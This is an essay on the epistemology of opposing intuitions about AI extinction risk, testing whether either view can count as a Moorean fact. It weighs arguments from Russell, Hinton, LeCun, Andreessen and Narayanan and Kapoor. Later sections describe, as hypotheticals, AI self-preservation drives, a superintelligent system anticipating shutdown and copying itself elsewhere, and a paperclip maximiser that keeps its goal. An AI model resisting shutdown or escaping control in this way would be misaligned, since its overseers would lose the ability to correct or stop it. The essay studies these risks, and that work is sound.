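# Conflicting common-sense intuitions about AI danger, and how much weight each deserves

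## The two intuitions and the argument from common sense

Computer scientists, investors, philosophers and the general public disagree about whether artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. Part of the disagreement is about technical questions of what AI systems will be able to do and whether people will be able to control them. Another part requires no technical knowledge, because many people on both sides find the answer obvious before they hear any argument. Philosophers call such a judgment an intuition, meaning a claim that seems true to someone who has not derived it from anything else.

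Two intuitions dominate the debate. The danger intuition is that creating beings smarter than humans is obviously dangerous. The tool intuition is that AI is software, software is a tool, and a tool cannot by itself wipe out humanity. People who hold either intuition are often more confident in it than in any argument against it. Both sides use a respectable pattern of reasoning to justify this confidence, though it can look like stubbornness.

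### The danger intuition

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expresses the danger intuition through a comparison he calls the gorilla problem. According to Campanella (2024), writing for Project Syndicate, the ancestors of modern gorillas gave rise by chance to the human lineage around ten million years ago. The two species still share almost 98% of their genes, but humans developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. "Their species has essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow," Russell says of gorillas in an interview carried by the NZ Herald. He does not want humans to be in the same position with superintelligent machines, which would be far more intelligent than humans. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell quotes an earlier expression of this worry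 by the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who wondered where humans would be if a machine came to think more intelligently than they do.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers behind modern neural networks, reaches the same conclusion by counting cases. In an interview quoted in *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning*, he asks how many examples anyone knows of a much less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one. His interviewer, Alex Kantrowitz, answers "Zero." But Fortune (2025) reported that at a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, Hinton gave one example, a baby controlling its mother, and proposed that developers build something like maternal care into AI. So his version of the intuition allows a less intelligent mind to keep control of a more intelligent one, if the more intelligent one cares about it.

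This argument does not require the machine to be malicious. *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017) uses ants instead of gorillas. People who clear land for a suburb do not hate ants, but they destroy ant colonies because they are more powerful and want something else.

These comparisons leave out the fact that people build AI systems, whereas gorillas did not design humans and ants do not write the builders' instructions. The tool intuition starts from that difference.

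### The tool intuition

In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published an essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his firm, a16z. He describes AI as a computer program like any other, which people own and control, and he calls the idea that it will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that evolution primed animals, but not AI, to fight for survival. AI has no wants or goals, he says, because it is not alive, and it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will". Andreessen grants that some of the people warning about AI helped create the technology, but he traces the fear to an old mythology that runs from Prometheus through *Frankenstein* to the *Terminator* films.

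Yann LeCun knows the technology well, having shared the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In TIME's *Yann LeCun*, a profile from his years as chief AI scientist at Meta, he dismisses existential fears as "preposterous" and compares them to an "apocalyptic cult". In May 2026 he still thought extinction fears were wrong, and he also called them "extremely destructive", according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). He said some high school students have become depressed after reading that AI will cause human extinction, which Fortune (2026) also reported. That may be a good reason to speak carefully, but it has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. LeCun also argues against the warnings themselves. Russell quotes him as saying that AI systems will have no instinct for self-preservation, and no other destructive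 "emotions", unless people build them in.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a worked-out position on this side of the debate, not just an intuition. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, presents AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They expect AI capabilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely, but deny that capability must turn into power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that humans became powerful through technology, with little change in their biology, and that people who work with AI will share in whatever it can do. They treat control as ordinary engineering, using audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and access rules that give a system only the resources its task needs. They also make testable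 predictions, for instance that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections.

They are also more guarded than Andreessen or LeCun. They aim to describe the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. A reader could accept their whole account of the median and still think extinction is a serious possibility in the tail.

### Moore's reply to the sceptic

The English philosopher G. E. Moore, who taught at Cambridge in the first half of the twentieth century, gave the classic defence of holding on to a plain judgment in the face of a clever argument. His opponent was the sceptic who denies that anyone has knowledge of the world outside the mind. Such a sceptic might argue like this:

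1. I cannot rule out that I am dreaming.
2. If I cannot rule out that I am dreaming, I do not know that I have hands.
3. So I do not know that I have hands.

The argument is valid: if the first two lines are true, the third has to be true as well. Moore's response was to hold up his hands. He was surer that he had them than he was of any premise implying that he did not know it. He could therefore turn the argument round:

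1. I know that I have hands.
2. If I cannot rule out that I am dreaming, I do not know that I have hands.
3. So I can rule out that I am dreaming.

This is the Moorean shift. Someone who makes it accepts that the original argument is valid, denies the conclusion, and infers that at least one premise is false. Moore did not have to explain how he could rule out that he was dreaming. He could even have accepted the sceptic's first premise and rejected the second, since an argument's validity does not show which premise is false.

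The American philosopher William Rowe named the "G. E. Moore shift" in a debate about God. Rowe, an atheist, argued that some suffering serves no greater good, that an all-powerful and wholly good being would have prevented such suffering, and that no such being therefore exists. Teaching notes from the University of Glasgow describe two strategies a theist can use against this argument. The direct attack is to find, for every instance of suffering, some good it may be connected to, but nobody has the information to do that. In the indirect attack, which is the shift, the theist starts from the existence of God, keeps the premise about what God would prevent, and concludes that the suffering did serve a greater good. A person can make the shift without any fault of logic and still be wrong, since Rowe thought some theists could reason this way rationally even though he believed their conclusion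 was false.

The argument then depends on how secure its starting point is. A Moorean fact is a claim so much better supported than any philosophical premise against it that people may reject an argument against it before finding the flaw. The standard example is the claim that one has hands. What qualifies a claim as a Moorean fact is a separate question.

### The extinction argument and its price

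Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, put the case for extinction in a form that is easy to test against Moore's method:

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
3. So AI systems will destroy humanity.

"Extremely powerful" means capable enough to threaten humanity's survival. The time frame is a few thousand years. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of autonomy so severe that humans can no longer make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI systems hold political control but allow people a good deal of freedom in their own lives.

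The three philosophers use the argument to sort the ways it could fail, which they call survival stories. In two of them, the first premise is false, either because scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough or because humanity bans the research. In the other two, AI does become powerful but the second premise is false, either because the systems' goals do not lead them to destroy humanity or because people reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

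Probability shows what it costs to reject the conclusion. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. When an argument is valid, every possible situation in which all its premises are true is also one in which its conclusion is true, and the conclusion may be true in other situations besides. Hence

P(conclusion) ≥ P(all the premises together).

Someone with a credence of 0.9 in the conjunction of the premises and 0.01 in the conclusion is therefore incoherent. They can fix this by raising the second credence to 0.9, lowering the first to 0.01, or moving both to a value in between, such as 0.3. The inequality doesn't determine which credence should change. Moore lowers his credence in the premises, while the sceptic thinks he should instead lower his credence that he knows he has hands.

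The rule concerns the premises together. Two premises that each deserve a credence of 0.9 may deserve only 0.8 in combination, and ten independent premises at 0.9 each come to about 0.35. Michael Shermer, the founding publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objected to the case for AI risk on the grounds that it is a conjunction of many separate claims. *Why We Should Be Concerned About Artificial Superintelligence*, a reply in the same magazine, accepts the rule about conjunctions but denies that the case is a single chain of claims. Better algorithms, faster hardware or advances in brain imaging could each lead to general-purpose AI, so the others could still do so if one failed. This is a fair answer for the first premise of the extinction argument, but a weaker one for the second, which has to hold for whichever kind of system results.

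The probability that both premises are true is the probability that AI becomes extremely powerful, multiplied by the probability that it destroys humanity if it does. Someone who puts the first at 0.9 and the overall probability of destruction at 0.01 can give destruction a probability of at most about 0.011 if extremely powerful AI exists. They must therefore be almost 99% confident that humanity would survive for thousands of years alongside systems able to destroy it. If they find that too bold and give the second premise a probability of 0.5, while keeping the overall probability at 0.01, they can give a probability of at most 0.02 to such systems ever existing.

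Cappelen and colleagues think these demands count against the optimist, who would have to be "unreasonably confident" in the survival stories to rule out any significant risk. But the dispute is about whether that confidence is unreasonable. Someone as sure that software cannot destroy humanity as Moore was that he had hands would accept 99% because it follows from what they already knew. The calculation should trouble anyone who is less sure of the tool intuition than that.

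### How each side makes the shift

Applied to the extinction argument, the sceptic's shift runs as follows:

1. Software will not destroy humanity.
2. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
3. So it is false that AI systems will destroy humanity if they become extremely powerful.

LeCun makes this shift with the single word "preposterous." Andreessen comes close to it when he questions his opponents' motives because their position is so extreme, although he also gives reasons, including that he sees no testable hypothesis in their claims. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the shift. They argue directly that capability need not become power, and whether that argument succeeds doesn't depend on what anyone finds absurd.

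The first line of the sceptic's shift also claims more than the tool intuition supports, because that intuition is about what a tool can do by itself. Cappelen and colleagues count misuse among the routes to destruction, so their conclusion would be true if a terrorist group wiped out humanity using a powerful AI system, even if the system was a tool throughout. Being certain that toasters do not come alive also gives little reassurance about a gradual loss of autonomy.

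Proponents of the extinction argument reject reassuring arguments in the same way. A typical reassuring argument is that AI is software that people build and own, that such software is safe to make however intelligent it becomes, and that AI smarter than humans is therefore safe to make. Someone with a strong intuition that AI is dangerous finds this conclusion absurd. They accept that people build and own AI, but infer that being built and owned by people does not make something safe.

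Russell reasons this way about several arguments he has heard from AI researchers. One is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is no cause for worry. Another is that machines have never killed millions of people, so they never will. He says such arguments "hardly merit refutation" and does not identify where each goes wrong.

Russell responds at more length to Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, who argues that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless phrase. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning it would also be meaningless to call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because humans let them. This is a Moorean shift with a firmer premise than most, because we can observe human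 power over chimpanzees and be surer of it than of a theory about the dimensions of intelligence. The reply shows that Kelly's point about dimensions cannot rule out machines gaining similar power over humans, though it does not establish that they will.

Both camps also attack each other's intuitions directly, which affects how much confidence a shift can start from. LeCun claims that AI will lack a drive for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell answers that almost any objective produces that drive, since a machine cannot achieve its objective once it is switched off. *Deadly by Default*, a primer written in a personal capacity by an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation concerned with AI risk, disputes the idea that AI systems simply do what people tell them. It argues that developers select systems that pass their tests, rather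 than writing in goals line by line, and that many different inner structures can pass the same tests. Much of the certainty that software cannot turn on its makers rests on the picture of a program following instructions. Someone who doubts that picture can still make the sceptic's shift, but with a lower credence in its first line, and so with weaker grounds for rejecting the premises of the extinction argument.

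## Philosophical theory: what makes a claim a Moorean fact, and whether one about AI can be

Moore did not think that feeling sure of something was enough to defeat an argument against it. His 1939 paper "Proof of an External World" set three conditions for a proof. The premise must differ from the conclusion, the conclusion must follow from it, and the speaker must know the premise. Merely believing it is not enough, even if it is true. People who call AI obviously dangerous or obviously harmless have usually shown only that they believe it strongly. Whether they could know it depends on what gives a common-sense claim its authority, which philosophers since Moore have explained in several ways.

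### Why some claims outrank arguments

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether common sense has any authority. Van Woudenberg and Peels note in *Why Common Sense Matters* that Immanuel Kant urged philosophers never to appeal to it in a dispute. Moore and the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought such appeals legitimate. In *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition*, Lemos describes how philosophers on their side use ordinary knowledge as data for testing philosophical theories. A theory that conflicts with the data is in trouble, much as a theory of tides would be if it implied that Dover has no high tide. Moore deliberately chose dull data, such as the claim in his essay "A Defence of Common Sense" that many people have lived on the surface of the earth.

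The usual definition of a Moorean fact comes from the American philosopher David Lewis. *Elusive Knowledge* (Lewis 1996) gives the example that people know a lot. Lewis found the opposing argument tempting, because it sounds contradictory to say that someone knows something but cannot rule out being wrong about it. But if forced to choose, he would rather accept that awkwardness than conclude that people know next to nothing.

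David Armstrong, an Australian philosopher, took the same attitude to motion. Zeno of Elea argued about 2,500 years ago that nothing moves. Armstrong allowed that philosophers may still not have fully understood Zeno's arguments, but he was certain that the arguments should persuade nobody. He treated the belief that it is rational to learn from past experience the same way, though David Hume had attacked it.

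Thomas Kelly, a philosopher at Princeton, discusses Armstrong's examples in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of his 2005 paper "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision, or Can the Skeptic Win?" He asks how anyone can reasonably reject an argument without finding a flaw in it. Either the argument has no flaw, or it has one that the reader is not well informed or sharp enough to see. A Moorean thinks the second explanation is always better when an argument attacks a Moorean fact. Kelly remarks that if this is dogmatism, it is a modest kind, because it relies on a low estimate of one's own abilities. Someone who rejects the extinction argument in this way must think it likelier that they have missed a flaw than that software could destroy humanity.

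He also points out that Lewis's definition has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a Moorean fact is more secure than the premises of every philosophical argument made so far. On the strong reading, it is also more secure than the premises of arguments nobody has thought of yet. That is a lot to claim about AI, a young subject where people are still producing new arguments.

William Lycan, another American defender of Moore, turned the idea into a comparison of plausibility. Set the common-sense claim beside the premises of the argument against it, and give up whichever is less plausible. Lycan thinks that a purely philosophical premise can never win. Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, objects that "plausible" could mean three things here, and that none of them helps Moore:

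- It could mean how believable a claim seems before anyone has thought about it. Most people then find it obvious that there are more positive whole numbers than even ones. The principle that two sets are equal in size exactly when their members pair off one to one takes more thought. But 1 pairs with 2, 2 with 4, 3 with 6 and so on without end, so the principle implies that there are just as many even numbers. Here people should keep the principle and give up what seemed obvious.
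- It could mean how believable a claim seems after careful reflection. In that case a sceptic who reflects carefully, and still finds the sceptical premises more believable, ought to remain a sceptic.
- It could mean how worthy of belief a claim really is. To call common sense more plausible is then only to repeat Moore's position, without giving a reason for it.

Rinard explains that Kelly had looked for a better defence in the way people test general principles, where one good counterexample can refute a principle. Kelly argued that the sceptic's principle about knowledge conflicts with very many particular judgments, such as that I know there is a table in front of me, so the principle should be rejected. Rinard replies that many particular judgments can all be wrong for the same reason. A gambler who thinks tails is due after every run of heads should use the principle that fair tosses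 are independent to correct all of those judgments. Pickavance (2011), in *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)*, also argues that Kelly's case against scepticism fails. Even if Kelly were right to favour cases over principles, that would not help either side of the AI debate, because both intuitions are general principles and the particular cases are things like this toaster or that troop of gorillas.

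Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, bases the privilege of Moorean facts on knowledge. What a person already knows is part of their evidence, and it is irrational to leave out evidence that bears on a question. Anyone who knows that there are wooden tables should therefore count that against a metaphysical theory that implies there are none. Kelly does not extend this to every firm opinion, because prejudices are not knowledge, although he admits that a prejudiced person may feel exactly as if they know.

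### Criteria for a Moorean fact

None of these philosophers offers a checklist, but their examples and reasons suggest five criteria:

- Nearly everyone accepts the claim, whatever their period or culture. Kelly concedes that people once took for granted false beliefs about the shape of the earth and the relative intelligence of races. He thinks there is nevertheless a "Hard Core" of common sense that does not vary in this way.
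- Many independent sources support it. Kelly notes that emeralds from many different places confirm "all emeralds are green" better than the same number from one mine.
- Ordinary experience keeps confirming it. Armstrong's claim that things move gets new support whenever someone crosses a room.
- Giving it up would be very costly, because so many other beliefs and practices would have to go too.
- It still seems certain after careful reflection, including reflection on the arguments against it.

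The beliefs that would have to be given up along with a claim count in its favour only if they have some support of their own. Gilbert Harman, an American philosopher, held that a person who discovers a contradiction in their beliefs should look for the smallest change that leaves the whole simple and coherent. Rinard tests this with a story about an isolated villager. Alice, a traveller, spends many evenings telling the villager about the outside world. Then Bert, who has an excellent record of spotting liars, says that Alice made it all up. Believing Bert means discarding everything the villager has learned about life beyond the village, so Harman's rule seems to favour believing Alice. But telling many stories doesn't make Alice honest. Beliefs about tables, money and islands mostly do have support of their own, which is why a theory that denies all of them is so hard to defend.

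### Whether philosophy can overturn common sense

Rinard also argues directly against giving common sense this privilege. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that science can overturn common sense. She claims that if science can, philosophy can too, because every scientific argument against common sense relies on a philosophical premise.

Rinard's main example is special relativity. People ordinarily assume there is a single fact about whether a piano recital and a baseball game happened at the same time. According to special relativity, the answer depends on the frame of reference, and no frame is the correct one. A rival theory, the neo-Lorentzian view, holds that one frame is correct, but it makes the same predictions, so no experiment could decide between the two. Most physicists and philosophers choose relativity because it is simpler, which means they trust the principle "prefer simpler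 theories" more than the common-sense idea of simultaneity. Rinard argues that if one philosophical principle can override a piece of common sense, an argument consisting only of such principles might too.

Rinard thinks the pattern is general. Common sense once held that the Earth stands still, and it still suggests that a table is solid all the way through. Astronomers and physicists have persuaded people that the Earth orbits the Sun and that a table is mostly empty space. In each case, she says, the theory that explained the data contradicted common sense, but the data alone did not, and some more complicated theory could have fitted the same data without contradicting it.

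The usual reply is that these scientific theories won acceptance through observation. Astronomers reasoned that if the Earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over a year, and in the nineteenth century they measured the shift. Physicists fired particles at thin gold foil and found that most went straight through, while a few bounced back. Kelly points out that a person can think a theory almost certainly false and still agree that some unlikely observation would make it credible. If that observation is then made, they have reason by their own standards to change their mind. Purely philosophical theories cannot win acceptance this way. Kelly's joking example is the theory that chairs do not exist, which would gain no support if everyone woke up tomorrow without enough places to sit.

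Rinard can reply, correctly, that observation never decides between theories that make the same predictions. But if nobody had looked at the sky, simplicity alone would have persuaded few people that the Earth moves. She also answers the objection that science has never undermined Moore's central examples. In her example, you agree to donate your hands for a cancer drug, and doctors tell you that you will wake up with perfect replicas. When you do, you should believe that your hands are gone, even though the replicas look and feel the same. This shows that evidence could overturn Moore's belief about his hands. However, the evidence here is an unusual course of events, and a philosopher relying on argument alone has nothing like it.

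Rinard's argument has a further gap. She compares the common-sense claim with each philosophical premise separately, but a person who accepts the whole argument must accept all its premises together. Suppose three premises deserve a credence of 0.7 each, and the common-sense claim they jointly contradict deserves 0.6. Each premise is more credible than the claim. Yet the premises can all be true only if the claim is false, so together they deserve at most 0.4, and the claim is still more likely than not. Her argument establishes that nobody may dismiss a philosophical argument unread, but not that such arguments often succeed against claims as secure as Moore's.

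Much of this dispute has little bearing on AI, because the argument that AI could cause human extinction is only partly philosophical. Experiments and engineering experience can help to answer whether AI systems will become extremely powerful, what goals training gives them, and whether people can detect and disable bad systems. Lycan and Kelly defend common sense against philosophical argument, but both accept that science can correct it. So even if the tool intuition were a Moorean fact, people who held it would still have to take account of evidence about how AI systems behave, as would people who held the danger intuition.

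### Whether a prediction can be a Moorean fact

Moore's examples are about the present and the past, but the argument about AI is about things that do not exist yet, so it matters whether a prediction can ever have the same standing. Some predictions seem to, such as that the sun will rise tomorrow or that a dropped stone will fall. In *Dogmatism and Moorean Reasoning*, Valaris gives the example of Mary, who knows that past Januaries in Moscow were cold and infers that next January will be cold too. Leaving aside general puzzles about the future, most of us would say that she knows it will be.

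A person need not be certain of a claim for it to be a Moorean fact. Rinard imagines a man who has never studied philosophy and thinks he is justified in being certain that the sun will rise. A philosopher then describes possible worlds in which one day it doesn't rise. Rinard thinks the man should stop claiming that his certainty is justified, but most epistemologists would say he can still believe the sun will rise, and even claim to know it. That is enough for a Moorean fact on Lewis's definition, which requires only that people know the claim better than they know the premises against it.

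A high probability is not enough for knowledge, however. Lewis points out that someone with one ticket in a fair lottery does not know that it will lose, no matter how many tickets there are, because it might win. A forecaster who has weighed the ways AI could destroy humanity and puts the risk at one in a million is in much the same position, and so is one who puts it at 99%. Both may have good reasons for their numbers, but neither knows what will happen.

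The sunrise differs from the lottery because the Earth's rotation explains why the sun will rise, and nobody knows of anything that might stop the rotation by tomorrow. The ticket-holder, by contrast, knows of a process that will make some ticket win. This fits Lewis's general account, on which a person knows something when their evidence rules out every possibility in which it is false, apart from possibilities they may properly ignore. People may ordinarily ignore the possibility that the Earth will stop turning tonight. The two sides disagree about whether people may also ignore the possibility that AI will destroy humanity. Lewis adds that nobody may properly ignore what is actually the case. So if AI is going to destroy humanity, no one now knows that it won't, however absurd the idea seems to them.

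We can be sure of some things about an unprecedented case. A stone that nobody has ever dropped will still fall when someone drops it, because it differs from other stones only in ways that do not affect falling. But someone who had only ever let go of stones might confidently expect a helium balloon to drop too, and would be wrong, because the balloon is lighter than the air around it.

Predictions about AI smarter than humans look more like the prediction about the balloon. Such a system would differ from every past tool in what it could work out and do without instructions. It would also differ from every species that has dominated another, because people would have built it and chosen how to train it. Each side can point to a difference that might undermine the other side's reasoning. Until someone knows which differences matter, neither prediction can be as secure as the prediction that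 a stone will fall.

### General claims and specific forecasts

Each intuition has a more general claim behind it that is far more secure. The intuition that AI is dangerous draws on the claim that a being with much more power than you, and with aims that conflict with yours, can do you serious harm. People learn this from bullies, armies and large animals. Andreessen and LeCun don't dispute it when they argue that AI will have no drive to survive or dominate. The intuition that AI is a tool draws on the claim that a thing with no aims of its own does not set out to hurt anyone. Russell doesn't dispute that when he mocks the argument from calculators, because he also thinks calculators are no threat.

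These two general claims are about as good candidates for Moorean facts as any in the debate, and they are compatible. The disagreement is about which will apply to future AI systems, and we can't infer that from either claim.

A specific forecast of extinction depends on three more claims: that AI systems will become powerful enough, that their aims will conflict with human survival, and that nobody will stop them in time. Someone who is 99% sure of the general claim about powerful beings, but gives each of these three an even chance if the earlier ones hold, should put the probability of extinction at about 12%. To predict survival with anything like Moore's confidence, a person must be nearly certain that at least one of the claims is false.

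The danger intuition is also easier to defend than the tool intuition because it is a weaker claim. To call something dangerous is to say that it carries a serious risk. Playing Russian roulette is dangerous even for someone who survives, and the danger intuition could likewise be correct even if AI never harms anyone. The tool intuition is that a tool *cannot* by itself wipe out humanity, which is wrong if there is a real chance that it could. The danger intuition loses this advantage if it is treated as a prediction that humanity will die out.

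### How the two intuitions measure up

Neither intuition is close to universally accepted, so neither belongs to a core of common sense that everyone shares. Polls would be needed to measure how widely people share each one, but Hinton and LeCun, who won the same prize for work in the same field, disagree about them. Leading anatomists, by contrast, do not disagree about Moore's example that people have hands. The disagreement about AI does not prove that both sides lack knowledge, because one of them may simply be mistaken.

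Both intuitions have less independent support than they seem to. Gorillas, chimpanzees and ants all serve as examples of less intelligent creatures at the mercy of more intelligent ones, but humans are the dominant species in each case, so the examples are no more independent than emeralds from one mine. Kelly similarly argues that a theory that denies the existence of twenty-dollar bills is in trouble, but hardly in more trouble if it also denies ten-dollar bills. Hinton's example of the baby and its mother involves a different kind of relationship, and it is evidence against the idea that the more intelligent party ends up in control. The tool intuition draws on a wider range of objects, from hammers to spreadsheets, but none of them was smarter than its user, which is the similarity that matters most here.

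Ordinary experience favours the tool intuition. Most people use software every day and find that it does roughly what they expect, or fails in ways that are merely annoying. Nobody has lived alongside a machine that outclasses humans at everything, so everyday experience supports the danger intuition only through the general claim about powerful beings. The tool intuition's advantage is smaller than it looks, though. Experience with a word processor is weak evidence about how a system that can make and carry out its own plans would behave. And no one could look back on human extinction, so the fact that no tool has caused it yet is weaker evidence of safety than a record of safe bridges or aircraft.

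Giving up either intuition would disturb far fewer other beliefs than giving up belief in tables. Someone who stopped believing that software is always a harmless tool could go on using a phone and a washing machine, and someone who stopped believing that smarter beings are dangerous could still lock the door at night and keep away from bears. Kelly distinguishes theories that contradict countless ordinary beliefs from those that contradict only one, and denying either intuition is much closer to the second kind. The money and effort that would be wasted if an intuition turned out to be wrong, however large, are not evidence that it is right.

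Reflection weakens both intuitions for many people. They hold the tool intuition less firmly when they learn that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour, and the danger intuition less firmly when they remember that people choose the training. But some people remain certain after years of thought. Russell and LeCun have both had plenty of time to reflect and are confident of opposite things, so certainty that survives reflection can't be enough to make a claim a Moorean fact.

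On these criteria, neither intuition is a Moorean fact. The tool intuition does somewhat better on everyday experience, but the danger intuition has the advantage of claiming less. A flat forecast of extinction or guarantee of survival does worse than either.

### What an intuition is worth if it is not a Moorean fact

Someone might give up the claim to Moorean certainty and still treat the intuition as evidence, since a claim can be evidence without being decisive. Common-sense intuitions can also conflict. Daily Nous' *Common Sense and Philosophical Method* describes common sense as contradicting itself under enough questioning, so that people have to reject some claims they find intuitive.

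Kelly considers this fallback in the dispute over tables and finds it unstable. If you know that there are tables, and you see that a theory implies there are none, you can conclude that the theory is false. It makes little sense to say only that the tables count somewhat against it. But this objection assumes that you know there are tables. Someone who admits that they do not know whether software could destroy humanity can consistently treat their intuition as uncertain evidence, so the fallback works better for AI than it does for tables.

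How much an intuition should change someone's credence in a claim depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the intuition is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the arguments alone leave someone with a credence of 30% that AI will destroy humanity. They also have the tool intuition, and they judge that they would be three times as likely to have it if humanity were going to survive. The odds of destruction then fall from 3 to 7 to 1 to 7, and their credence falls to 12.5%. If they had the danger intuition instead, and it were three times as likely if AI were going to destroy humanity, their credence would rise to about 56%.

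These changes are large, but far too small to count as a Moorean dismissal. To lower the probability from 30% to 1%, the tool intuition would have to be about 42 times as likely if humanity were going to survive as if it were not. Moore's experience of his hands could justify a change that large, because people without hands hardly ever have the experience of seeing and feeling two. Nobody has shown that intuitions about new technology are nearly as reliable.

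An intuition with this sort of weight gives a person good reason to look hard for the flaw in an opposing argument and to want better evidence before changing their mind. They can also use it in their own thinking even if it will never persuade an opponent, since Kelly is right that evidence can be good without being persuasive. But it does not excuse them from considering the argument, and precautions still make sense, because a 12.5% chance of destroying humanity would still be an extraordinary danger.

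Knowing a claim does not entitle anyone to decide in advance that future evidence against it must be misleading. Kelly describes a man who tosses a fair coin until he knows it is fair, then infers that any evidence of bias would be misleading. When the coin later lands heads again and again, he ignores it. Kelly thinks this is plainly unreasonable, because the run of heads destroys the knowledge the man was relying on. By contrast, when Kelly gets letters at home addressed to a Frederick Jacobs, he rightly still believes that no such person lives there, since he knows who lives in his own house. Someone who plans to treat every alarming result about AI as hype, or every reassuring one as a trick, is behaving like the man with the coin, and may have known less than he did to begin with.

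## Philosophical theory: how to choose between opposed intuitions

An intuition can count as evidence even if it falls short of being a Moorean fact. But many people find both intuitions plausible, or respect someone who holds the one they reject, and want to know which deserves more weight. They have to choose between the two only if both can't be true.

### Whether the two intuitions conflict

Someone who thinks software will never be more than an elaborate calculator can accept both the danger intuition and the tool intuition. The danger intuition is about beings smarter than humans, whether or not software could ever be one. The tool intuition is only about software, so a person who accepts it can still hold any view about what would happen if people made a smarter being in some other way, perhaps by altering human genes. Andreessen may be in this position. When he says that AI will not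 come alive any more than a toaster will, he gives no reason to think that a living thing much cleverer than us would be safe.

To get a contradiction, we need three claims:

1. Creating a being smarter than humans would carry a real risk that it wipes out humanity by itself.
2. No software could wipe out humanity by itself.
3. Some software will be a being smarter than humans.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. People who fear extinction usually accept claims 1 and 3 and reject claim 2. People who accept claim 2 can reject either of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing and trust people to stay in control, so they have more reason to reject claim 1 than claim 3.

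Claim 1 also goes further than the danger intuition, because something can be dangerous without threatening extinction. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* starts from the premise that AI is likely to change life on Earth more, in a short time, than anything since our species began. Change that fast is hard to steer, especially when powerful parties want different things, so it could go very badly for people. The argument doesn't require any machine to be smarter than a person, and it gives no probability of extinction.

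A person can also think that AI is only a tool and fear what others will do with it. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish extinction through accident or misuse from extinction through AI systems whose goals clash with ours. Their example of misuse is a system built to design medicines, which researchers showed could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reject the standard argument that superintelligent AI threatens human existence, but they think badly designed or badly used AI could do very significant damage.

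### What the two sides disagree about

The remaining dispute is about whether AI will be an agent, whether it will exceed us, and whether people can keep control of it.

An agent pursues goals and chooses its own means to them. A chess program does this in a small way, but Müller and Cannon ask how a program limited to a chessboard could act beyond it and threaten anyone. They think the standard argument for extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that AI will escape our control assumes an intellect like ours but greater, while the claim that an AI could have any goal assumes only skill at finding the means to a fixed goal. An intellect like ours could reflect on its goals, as humans do, and might abandon a senseless or murderous one.

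Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill at finding means is enough for the whole argument. He imagines an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. The only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would produce. Switching would nearly always produce fewer, so it keeps its goal. It might switch if, for instance, a more powerful AI threatened to destroy it and offered it a huge number of paperclips for helping with conservation. Häggström leaves open whether objective moral truths, if there are any, could lead it to change its goal. His reply undermines the hope that a clever enough machine must become a good one, but people with the tool intuition can still deny that developers will build machines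 with a single fixed goal.

Machines already exceed every person at chess and Go, and nobody thinks this makes them a threat to humanity. The extinction argument depends on something closer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls superintelligence, an intellect far better than ours in almost every domain. Many possible AIs fall between the two. One might surpass people at programming and persuasion but still need them to run power stations and make its chips.

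People who expect humans to keep control often point to that dependence. Swoboda and colleagues describe a popular argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it can stop a dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one." Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice and turn the computers off. By 2023, however, he was warning of existential risk, mainly from misuse. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligent machine would foresee an attempt to turn it off and could copy itself elsewhere first. They think stopping before anyone builds such a machine is more promising, but they doubt that people would recognise the danger in time or agree to hold back. No leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation,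 proposed in 2023.

The failure of one voluntary appeal is weak evidence about what companies or governments would do after a serious accident. The answer about switching the machine off works only if the machine outclasses people at nearly everything, so the dispute about control depends heavily on the dispute about how far AI will surpass people.

### Criteria for breaking the tie

Intuitions may help with these questions if we can tell which to trust. A criterion for choosing between them is useful only if intuitions that meet it are more likely to be true than those that don't.

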